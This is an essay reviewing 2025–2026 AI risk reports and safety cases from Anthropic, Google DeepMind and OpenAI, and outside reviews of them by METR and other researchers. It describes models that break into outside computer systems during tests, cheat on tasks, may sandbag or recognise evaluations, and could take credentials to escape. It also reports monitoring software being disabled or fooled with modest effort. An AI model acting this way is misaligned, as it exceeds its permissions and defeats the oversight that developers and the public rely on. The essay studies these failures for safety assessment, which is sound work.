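Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers the company's models as a whole and rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. It rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that a model would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It rates the risk from AI that automates research as "very low". For new types of weapons, the rating is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

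None of these phrases is defined as a probability, and Anthropic does not say whether "very low" is lower than "very low but not negligible". It is more precise about severity. It gave an example of the sabotage it was most concerned about: actions that make a global catastrophe at least 50 per cent more likely. But readers can't convert that increase into an absolute risk without a figure for how likely a catastrophe was to begin with.

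Anthropic does not define likelihood precisely, but it gives two examples. It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved in everything the models did. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider sabotage highly plausible. Opus 4.6 was somewhere between the two, so readers still have to do most of the work of judging how likely sabotage was.

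Without a scale, "very low" could mean a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the expected harm from a catastrophe is a thousand times greater at 1 in 100. Readers in the climate experiments misread even phrases that had official definitions. As far as the published research shows, nobody has run the same experiment on these reports, but there is no reason to expect readers to do better with a phrase that has no official definition.

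Anthropic's refusal to invent a number is defensible, because a number could suggest false precision. But the company could have asked each person who wrote the report for a range and published the lowest and highest figures. Even a spread as wide as 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000 would be worth knowing.

Anthropic also dropped a doubt within the February report's summary. It recorded "substantial uncertainty" about new weapons, but one page later, directly after the table of four ratings, it wrote that it believed risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", without mentioning that uncertainty.

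### Why some ratings became "low"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. In it, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that the company does not plan to release. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the report's argument claim by claim in his long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

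The new argument begins with a sum. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would show up across many situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the contribution to the total risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

As Mowshowitz points out, the sum is true by definition, and it is useful only to someone who can measure its parts. Anthropic describes those parts in words rather than numbers. For example, it claims safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment. If "likely" means that safeguards prevent 70 per cent of the harm rather than 90 per cent, three times as much harm gets through.

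The structure is still an improvement because critics can see which claims matter most. Anthropic says it is less confident about context-dependent misalignment than about pervasive misalignment. It also warns that several claims would fail together if models were better at hiding their abilities than it believes. Rating each pathway separately tends to obscure this kind of shared weakness.

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. So the rating rose mainly because Anthropic was less sure of its estimate, which had barely changed. The Nimrod project team, by contrast, had classed an unknown risk as "Tolerable". Anthropic's error, if it is one, is in the safer direction, but the rating also merges residual uncertainty with residual risk, so a reader who sees only "low" cannot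 tell which of them changed. The February wording for new weapons was more informative because it stated both the level and how uncertain it was.

Mowshowitz makes the simpler objection that the overall risk cannot be "very low" when Anthropic rated one part of it, the risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model, as "low". He would have leaned towards calling the overall risk "medium", but concedes that without strict definitions the choice is partly intuitive.

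| Date | Main subject | Rating of misalignment risk | Stated confidence or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | "Moderately confident" about goals and abilities; no agreed probability |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Weaker case against goals that appear only in unusual situations |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Red-teaming covered one key component of the monitoring system |
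| August 2026 | All current models, including Model 2 | Low | Arguments probably still support "very low", but uncertainty has grown |

The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon changed for a different reason. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block requests for help with such weapons, and it listed these classifiers among its protections in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic had not noticed. In August, Anthropic changed the February rating from "very low" to "low".

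In safety case terms, this was an undermining defeater, like a test log from the wrong version of the software. The February argument may have been reasonable for the safeguards Anthropic believed it had, but nobody had checked that they were running everywhere. The company deserves credit for publicly correcting an old rating when it could have limited the new one to August onwards.

The risk rating for automated research is harder to follow. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating stayed at "low", but with less conviction than before because the company's best tests had become too easy for its models. However, the February rating was "very low", and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the evidence did not adequately support that rating.

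### A report that no longer has to reach a set conclusion

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its policy for managing catastrophic risk as its models improve. Under the version in force in 2025, once a model passed a certain threshold, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) quote this commitment in a post introducing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. A launch depends on such a document, so the people writing it know which conclusion the company needs. If they cannot reach that conclusion honestly, the company has to stop or break its promise.

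Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and loosened that connection. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the new policy, the company expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report gives Anthropic's view of the level of risk, which the company then weighs against the benefits of its work. In February, Anthropic concluded that its activities to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

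Authors have less reason to exaggerate safety under this policy, because a rating of "low" instead of "very low" does not stop anything. The August report fits this explanation. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, was impressed by how much alarming information Anthropic volunteered. But Anthropic was also candid in the 2025 pilot, under the old policy, when no decision depended on the result, so authors may be more open whenever a report cannot stop a launch. The August changes also followed incidents that were already public, which would have made it awkward to leave the rating unchanged.

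Anthropic still has some of the old motive to rate risk as low. A low rating makes the cost-benefit test easier to pass, and Anthropic judges both the costs and the benefits. Customers, investors and legislators also read the ratings. METR objected to the rating for automated research in the first report under the new policy, so removing the gate was not enough to prevent weakly supported conclusions.

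One drawback of the change is that Anthropic could now report a high risk, judge that the benefits were greater and carry on. The old policy would have obliged the company to act if it honestly found the risk unacceptable. Mowshowitz would prefer commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that", made in advance and kept even when they seem excessive. He expects developers to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless.

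### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, with "High" below "Critical". In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests.

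This rule reverses the usual burden of proof. A lack of proof counts in favour of caution, whereas before the Challenger launch it counted in favour of flying. Suppose OpenAI's staff test a model and think it 20 per cent likely to have reached Critical. If the company went by the most probable answer, it would put the model in the lower category, but under "cannot rule out" it must use the higher one.

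The rule also gives a company more reason to test well, because the company must apply the stricter controls unless it has evidence of safety. If it had to apply them only when it had evidence of danger, it could avoid them by testing less.

Anthropic similarly wrote its sabotage report for Opus 4.6 to the standard for a higher level of ability, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement about whether the model had reached that level.

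Readers cannot tell from the rule how much doubt remains. Strictly speaking, nobody can rule anything out, so OpenAI must treat some possibilities as too remote to count, but "cannot rule out" does not show whether the cutoff is 1 per cent or 20. The phrase did at least show in August that OpenAI was unsure, whereas someone who saw only the label "Critical" in September could not tell whether the company had found new evidence or was acting on the same doubt.

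The rule also doesn't settle whether a model should be released. Once OpenAI treated Astra as Critical, the decision to release it depended on whether the access limits and refusals were good enough. If the company had to rule out every way those safeguards could fail, it could never release such a model. It has to judge instead whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it needs to tell readers how confident it is in that judgement.

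### The incidents of July and August 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their cyber safeguards for a test, and that another company's test environment had connected them to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

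None of the pathways Anthropic listed in 2025 or February 2026 describes a model attacking strangers' computers during a test. Anthropic defined sabotage as tampering with the organisation in which a model works, and it focused on use inside Anthropic. In the pilot, it did warn that Opus 4 might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts, and that its evidence gave less reassurance about one-off actions than about long plans. In February it admitted that its automatic monitors missed some internal use and all external use, and that it had not tested them end to end.

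Anthropic had also considered whether a model can tell that it is in a test, mainly out of concern that the model might then behave better than usual and make the results misleading. In one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 instead behaved worse because it mistook the real world for a test. It had recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", according to Anthropic's response as quoted in a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar.

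The delay in finding the incidents does more to weaken Anthropic's earlier argument. In February, Anthropic argued that modest safeguards were enough for many pathways because it would need to detect only a handful of clear sabotage attempts in order to respond. The letter says that the first incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The February argument was about internal use, not tests in another company's environment, so the incidents do not refute it directly. But they show that evidence of serious misbehaviour by a model could sit in the company's records for months before anyone looked, and Mowshowitz reasonably asks why readers should be sure that Anthropic would notice elsewhere.

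The incidents are much weaker evidence about the rating. Breaking into a few organisations' computers is far from contributing to a global catastrophe, and the risk of such a catastrophe could have been very low throughout. But an event nobody had listed is evidence against the claim that the list of pathways was representative.

Afterwards, Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges in the August report that the isolated environments where it runs models may be misconfigured, and it mostly plans on the assumption that a model could get out. It also gives more detail about monitoring, including that a filter meant to reduce false alarms had in two cases discarded most of the genuine alarms. This is more useful than a general statement that monitoring is imperfect, because engineers can measure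 the same loss again after they change the filter.

The August report lists the same eight pathways. Cybersecurity is still not one of its main threat models, although cybersecurity incidents prompted the higher rating. A GSN diagram of the report would therefore have no goal that those incidents could be attached to as evidence. Mowshowitz understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but he thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

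### Are these documents safety cases?

Buhl and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable models adopt safety cases, a method used in the nuclear and aviation industries. They thought companies and governments could both use them to make decisions, but set out what still had to happen before this could work.

Anthropic's documents contain most parts of a safety case: claims, evidence, reasoning that connects the two, and a description of the setting. The pilot lacks the top-level claim that the system is safe enough. Bowman and colleagues say they chose the term "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that they were arguing for a level of risk fixed in advance, when they only meant to describe the existing level. After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to write "Risk Cases" for a similar reason.

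The older term, "safety case", has persisted. In a footnote to the pilot, Anthropic calls the document "this safety case", and its lead author later gave a talk titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The choice of term matters because a reader who hears "safety case" will expect somebody to have decided how much risk is acceptable. Under the new policy, Anthropic makes that judgement in a separate discussion of risks and benefits, where the acceptable level of risk depends on how much good the company believes it is doing.

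Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argued in 2026, from the perspective of traditional safety engineering, that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but made too little use of the methods that established industries developed along with it. The incidents lend this some support. If Anthropic had done a conventional hazard analysis of its test environments, it might well have asked what a model without cyber safeguards would do with an unexpected internet connection. But engineers have yet to show that these methods work as well for a general-purpose model as they do for a nuclear plant, which has a fixed design and a known purpose.

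Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce strong safety cases if AI advances quickly. Such a case would show with high confidence that a very powerful system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he argues that a company in a close race would have little time to gather the evidence and strong reasons to go ahead without it.

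Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is roughly what one would expect from Greenblatt's argument. But one company's change of policy is weak evidence for a prediction about the whole industry, and his argument is about much more dangerous systems than those Anthropic has assessed so far. A developer that could not make a high-assurance case could still publish an honest account of the risk it was running, which is roughly the purpose of a risk report. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has written a document that it presents as a safety case, and outside reviewers have looked for flaws in it.

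## What do outside reviewers of AI safety cases find?

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". An external review by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), found that the case did not justify that claim. METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments and agreed with the main conclusion each time, but in the latest review it thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish that conclusion.

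### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's safety case deals with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as good as the best humans at acting without its overseers noticing (stealth), and to know enough about itself and its surroundings to use that knowledge (basic situational awareness). DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five stealth tasks and eleven awareness tasks, and concluded from the poor results that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

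The stealth level comes from a comparison with employees. Companies already watch their staff, and DeepMind argued that this has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging their employers. If a company watches a model at least as closely, the model would need to be as good at hiding as those people to sabotage it.

If severe harm needs both stealth and awareness, a model that lacks either one can't cause it, so the logic is sound. But DeepMind's chances of being wrong about the two abilities are not independent, because a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and so fail both sets of tasks. If the chances were independent and each were 10 per cent, there would be only a 1 per cent chance that the model had both abilities. The possibility of sandbagging makes that chance higher.

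### How the review worked

The review team's six members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, and Robin Bloomfield, one of its inventors, helped design the review. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the headline claim before the work began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from public documents.

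The team followed Nancy Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' confirmation bias. That aim made a negative verdict likely, so the team's individual objections are more informative than its verdict.

Most of those objections came early. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, and together they noticed many of the problems that they developed over the following weeks. They say they might have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing information if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind. A short first reading can therefore find many problems, at least when a case has gaps this large.

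### Undefined terms and a missing qualifier

DeepMind did not define "severe harm". In another paper, it had said that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that the developer still has to say which harms its safety case covers, because nobody can check a claim about an undefined property. They set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

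DeepMind also did not specify whether its claim covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and software around it. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system, which had eleven components, and found that DeepMind had tested only the language model. The other ten matter because they can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that knows little about its surroundings may find that information in its instructions or in notes from earlier sessions. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not explain whether that meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

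The wording of the headline claim matters most for how a reader understands the remaining doubt. In the summary of their paper, DeepMind's researchers call the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. In the paper's diagram of the argument, the claim is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, without Toulmin's qualifier or any mention of scheming. After asking DeepMind, the reviewers understood that the broader scope was intentional, because the company expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming.

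Barrett and colleagues listed twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already published. For example, DeepMind acknowledged that a model may act too fast for people to supervise, that companies may supervise it less closely than they supervise their staff to save money, and that the human results used for comparison were few and noisy. The reviewers praised this unusual candor. But DeepMind neither estimated how much risk these doubts added nor explained why the risk was acceptable. It said only that it expected the case to hold for the near future, by which it meant immediate successors within four months. The reviewers had to assume that DeepMind had accepted the doubts, since it had drawn its conclusion anyway.

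A four-month limit is better than none, but it does not depend on anything the model does. The safety case relies on the model lacking abilities that its developer is working to improve, because planning, awareness of its surroundings and an understanding of what people believe all make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which behaviour in a new model would invalidate the case.

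### What the tests support

The reviewers weighed the test results using the likelihood comparison used in Assurance 2.0. They gave their conclusions in words because any probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
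| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The evidence gives moderate support to claims about how the model did on these tasks, and weak support to claims about what it could do in use. This is partly because the awareness tasks are so alike. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can't finish a job without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model that has the awareness being tested could also fail by giving up early or using its tools badly, and a test that lasts one session can't detect awareness that builds up over many sessions.

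The reviewers found two of the five stealth tasks informative: one in which the model has to cover up what it has done, and one in which it has to get past an automatic monitor. They counted two more as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection, but the reviewers said this test measures persuasion more than stealth, so it should carry little weight for or against the claim.

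The possibility of sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, limits all of these results. Suppose a model with both abilities had a 20 per cent chance of hiding them. It would then fail the tests at least 20 per cent of the time, so a harmless model could be at most five times as likely to fail as a dangerous one, however many tasks DeepMind added. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had no proof that the model was not sandbagging. Nobody could prove this, but DeepMind could have estimated how much its conclusion depended on the assumption, and it did not.

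### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's comparison with employees rests on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling in the paper, and they offered two examples of people causing severe harm under such oversight.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

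The CrowdStrike incident is a counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it, because staff under ordinary oversight caused a loss well above $1 billion, but the Knight Capital incident is not, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold.

Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm. A saboteur would have to find a change that does enough damage and then get it past the company's checks. CrowdStrike's outage shows that those checks can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. A model with strong programming skills and the right access might therefore need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed, particularly if a single success was enough, even if the model was caught afterwards. But companies release vast numbers of updates without such a disaster, and one outage can't show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

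The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised positions from its controls. He did not intend the loss, which was far above the threshold. DeepMind could reply that he was exceptionally good at concealment, but it never defined "top human-level stealth", so nobody could say whether he had reached that level.

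A more serious problem is that the reviewers, who had no special access, described a danger missing from Anthropic's list of pathways to harm. In their scenario, a safety researcher tests a model in an environment with powerful credentials and unrestricted internet access. The model takes the credentials and establishes itself on computers outside the company. The reviewers judged this moderately plausible and thought that stealth and situational awareness would help the model but were not necessary. They published the scenario in April 2026, three months before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Those incidents happened at another company and fell far short of severe harm.

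### A research paper or a launch document?

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. The model card, DeepMind's public summary of the model, cites the case. But the company's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been only an experiment in how to argue that a model is safe. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a launch decision.

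Some of the reviewers' criticism applies only if DeepMind relied on the case to release a model. The case would then have needed a hazard log, numerical risk targets and a description of who would supervise the model, which researchers don't need when they are trying out a form of argument. The same condition applies to the reviewers' point that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing alone can't establish.

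The objections to the wording and the evidence hold either way, because a research paper's conclusions also have to follow from its results. The document's unclear purpose is a fault in itself, since a reader of the model card could mistake an experiment for the reason DeepMind considered the model safe. DeepMind could have prevented this by stating in one sentence which decision, if any, the case was meant to support.

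### METR and the pilot report

METR had far better access to Anthropic than Barrett and colleagues had to DeepMind. Anthropic supplied the full text of its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, a draft of an internal review and answers to a checklist of ten assumptions, one of which was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

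METR agreed less with Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that some deception is simple, and that a model might learn in training to recognise a test, or to keep quiet about a bad aim, without writing down any reasoning about it. Anthropic's evaluations could miss such "instinctual" reasoning. METR still considered it unlikely in Opus 4, because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable.

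A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic monitors what a model writes while it works through a problem. If training penalises the model for writing about cheating, the model may stop writing about it but keep cheating, which makes the monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR could not have found this in the published text.

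An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and seventeen minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues. Anthropic's changes improved the report but removed much of the evidence of the first draft's quality. In 2026 METR began to publish two reviews of each document, one of the text it first received and one that allowed for Anthropic's changes. METR (2026) advises readers to start with the first.

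### Models that recognise tests

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the overall risk rating, "very low but not negligible". But a large part of the case for that rating is the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment, and METR was uncertain about that claim.

Anthropic's assessment relied heavily on invented situations, including traps in which a model with bad aims might be tempted to act on them. METR expected that models could recognise these situations as artificial. If so, good behaviour in the tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, unless Anthropic also measured how often the model recognised a test and how that affected its behaviour. METR found no thorough analysis of either.

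METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and detection methods for the two models. Cheating on a programming task also falls far short of a coherent plan to cause a catastrophe. But the examples show that the assessment was not sensitive enough to find everything, and METR thought the assessment might have missed worse behaviour.

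METR said that it would have been less confident in the rating if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use does provide some evidence, but it is limited. Anthropic was mainly concerned about use inside the company, which the public would not see. The first of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months, so a few weeks without reports can't rule out many incidents. Evidence from public use also arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model.

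Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft. In its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. It remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals. In three weeks, a company can clarify an argument but can't easily run new experiments.

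During the exchange, Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage used a flawed method, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such sabotage than the published score suggested. This left METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company surveyed its staff. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Anthropic relied on this survey in the sabotage report and in the automated research section of its February 2026 Risk Report, which METR reviewed that spring.

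Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted only those five and reported that all of them had changed their minds or had been thinking of a different threshold. Nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. In the reactor case, this would be like repeating only the trials in which the software failed. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure.

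METR (2026) explains in its summary of the original review that one of the five never answered the question directly, and that Anthropic had counted that person as a no. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up.

That threshold is also a problem, because the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 per cent, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result. A larger sample, which METR also wanted, would not have fixed this. Employees could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, which may have influenced their answers. METR had also learned from its own trials that developers are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

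METR also objected that Anthropic's argument covered only whether a model could automate research completely. METR said progress could still accelerate dangerously if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low" if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic was expected to make two corrections: to mention the person who had not answered, and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", the word used in the survey. Neither correction addresses the main objection, that the survey could not support such a low rating.

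METR published this review in May 2026. It does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced in April.

### Access, time and independence

| Document | Length of review | Private information | Developer's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | Three months | Clarification of the headline claim | Could comment on a draft |
| Anthropic's pilot report | Ten weeks | Full text, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | Checked it for confidential information |
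| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report | Three weeks | Full text, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto publication |
| Anthropic's section on automated research | Seven weeks | Survey questions, internal review, summaries of the follow-up conversations | Could veto publication |

Barrett and colleagues chose to review a public document. METR worked by agreement with Anthropic, which decided what to share. METR does not say in its reviews who paid for them, and Barrett and colleagues name no funder in their acknowledgements. Readers need this information to judge how independent a reviewer is.

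The team with the least access reached the most negative verdict. One explanation is that access resolves doubts, and METR did drop several objections after Anthropic answered them privately. Another is that reviewers who depend on a company's cooperation become more lenient. Barrett and colleagues also asked whether DeepMind had proved its claim, while METR mainly asked whether Anthropic's conclusion was true, and used its own evidence to decide. This difference in questions could alone explain the pattern, since METR also answered no when it asked the narrower question of whether Anthropic's evidence supported its rating for automated research.

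Anthropic never used its veto over publication, and METR published an unfavourable review while the veto was in place. METR was also free to say publicly that a review was in progress, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. Even so, a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may soften its wording without being asked. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only confidential details.

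Both teams relied heavily on company information they had not verified, so a company that wanted to mislead them could probably have done so. Barrett and colleagues accepted DeepMind's test scores as published and examined what followed from them. METR could not verify Anthropic's figures for the computing power used in training, which it needed to judge how far Opus 4 had advanced beyond earlier models. To check the answers to its checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistency in that interview.

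Readers in turn have to trust METR. In several places METR withdrew an objection because of something Anthropic had told it in confidence, so readers aren't told the full reason. METR did check the passages Anthropic had removed from the public versions and found the reasons for removing them broadly fair, which outsiders could not have done themselves.

### What reading a safety case can't reveal

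A reviewer who questions the developer can find a flaw in the argument or prompt the company to check a fact, but this does little to help with a fact that nobody has thought to check. For example, Anthropic failed to run its weapons filters on contractors' conversations. METR was reviewing Anthropic's documents for part of the time that the filters were off, but it did not examine the sections on weapons. If it had, it would have read that the filters were in place, because the people who wrote those sections believed they were.

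METR recognised that an absence of reports proves little. In October 2025 it advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a statement such as "we found nothing concerning" would be stronger evidence. In March 2026 it recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from about 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. These recommendations were more useful than another opinion on whether the risk was "very low", because Anthropic could act on them.

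No one has to commission an outside review every time. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, could have requested one for the August 2026 Risk Report but did not.

METR has also begun to gather its own evidence instead of waiting for a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. A reviewer could not have learned either of these things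 from even an honest description of the monitoring software.

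## What changes in procedure are proposed, and is there evidence that they work?

Most proposed safety-case procedures are meant to change what an author or manager gains or loses by mentioning a doubt. After models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, AI developers adopted several of these procedures in the autumn of 2026, so they have had little time to find out whether the procedures work.

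| Pressure | Proposed change | What would suggest that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assumes that someone else has checked | Several approvers who can each refuse, and who answer for the result | They refuse something the company wanted |
| Nobody looks at a closed item again | Approval with conditions, an expiry date and events that reopen the case | An approval lapses and work stops |
| Objections disappear on the way up | Written dissent, with protection for the dissenter | Approvers read the objections, and the objectors keep their jobs |
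| Outsiders see only what the company shows them | Evaluators who work inside the company | They publish findings that the company dislikes |
| Managers read only the summary | A test of whether the manager understands the argument | Somebody fails, and the decision waits |

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most capable models. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. They don't cover the model's later use by staff or the public.

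OpenAI wants a company to write a structured safety argument before such a run begins. To show that training won't teach the model to misbehave, staff would review the training data and correct any grading program that rewards cheating. They would also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels above which the run is blocked. To show that the model can't escape, they would use partly trained versions of it to attack their own isolated environments. They would also need live monitoring, and would store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them, to preserve the evidence for the next safety case.

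Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the guidelines' other headings, including dissent, audits, the ability to undo a run, and the completeness of the residual risks. He worries that the approach relies on listing dangers. Anthropic's lists of pathways to harm, for instance, did not include the break-ins of that summer.

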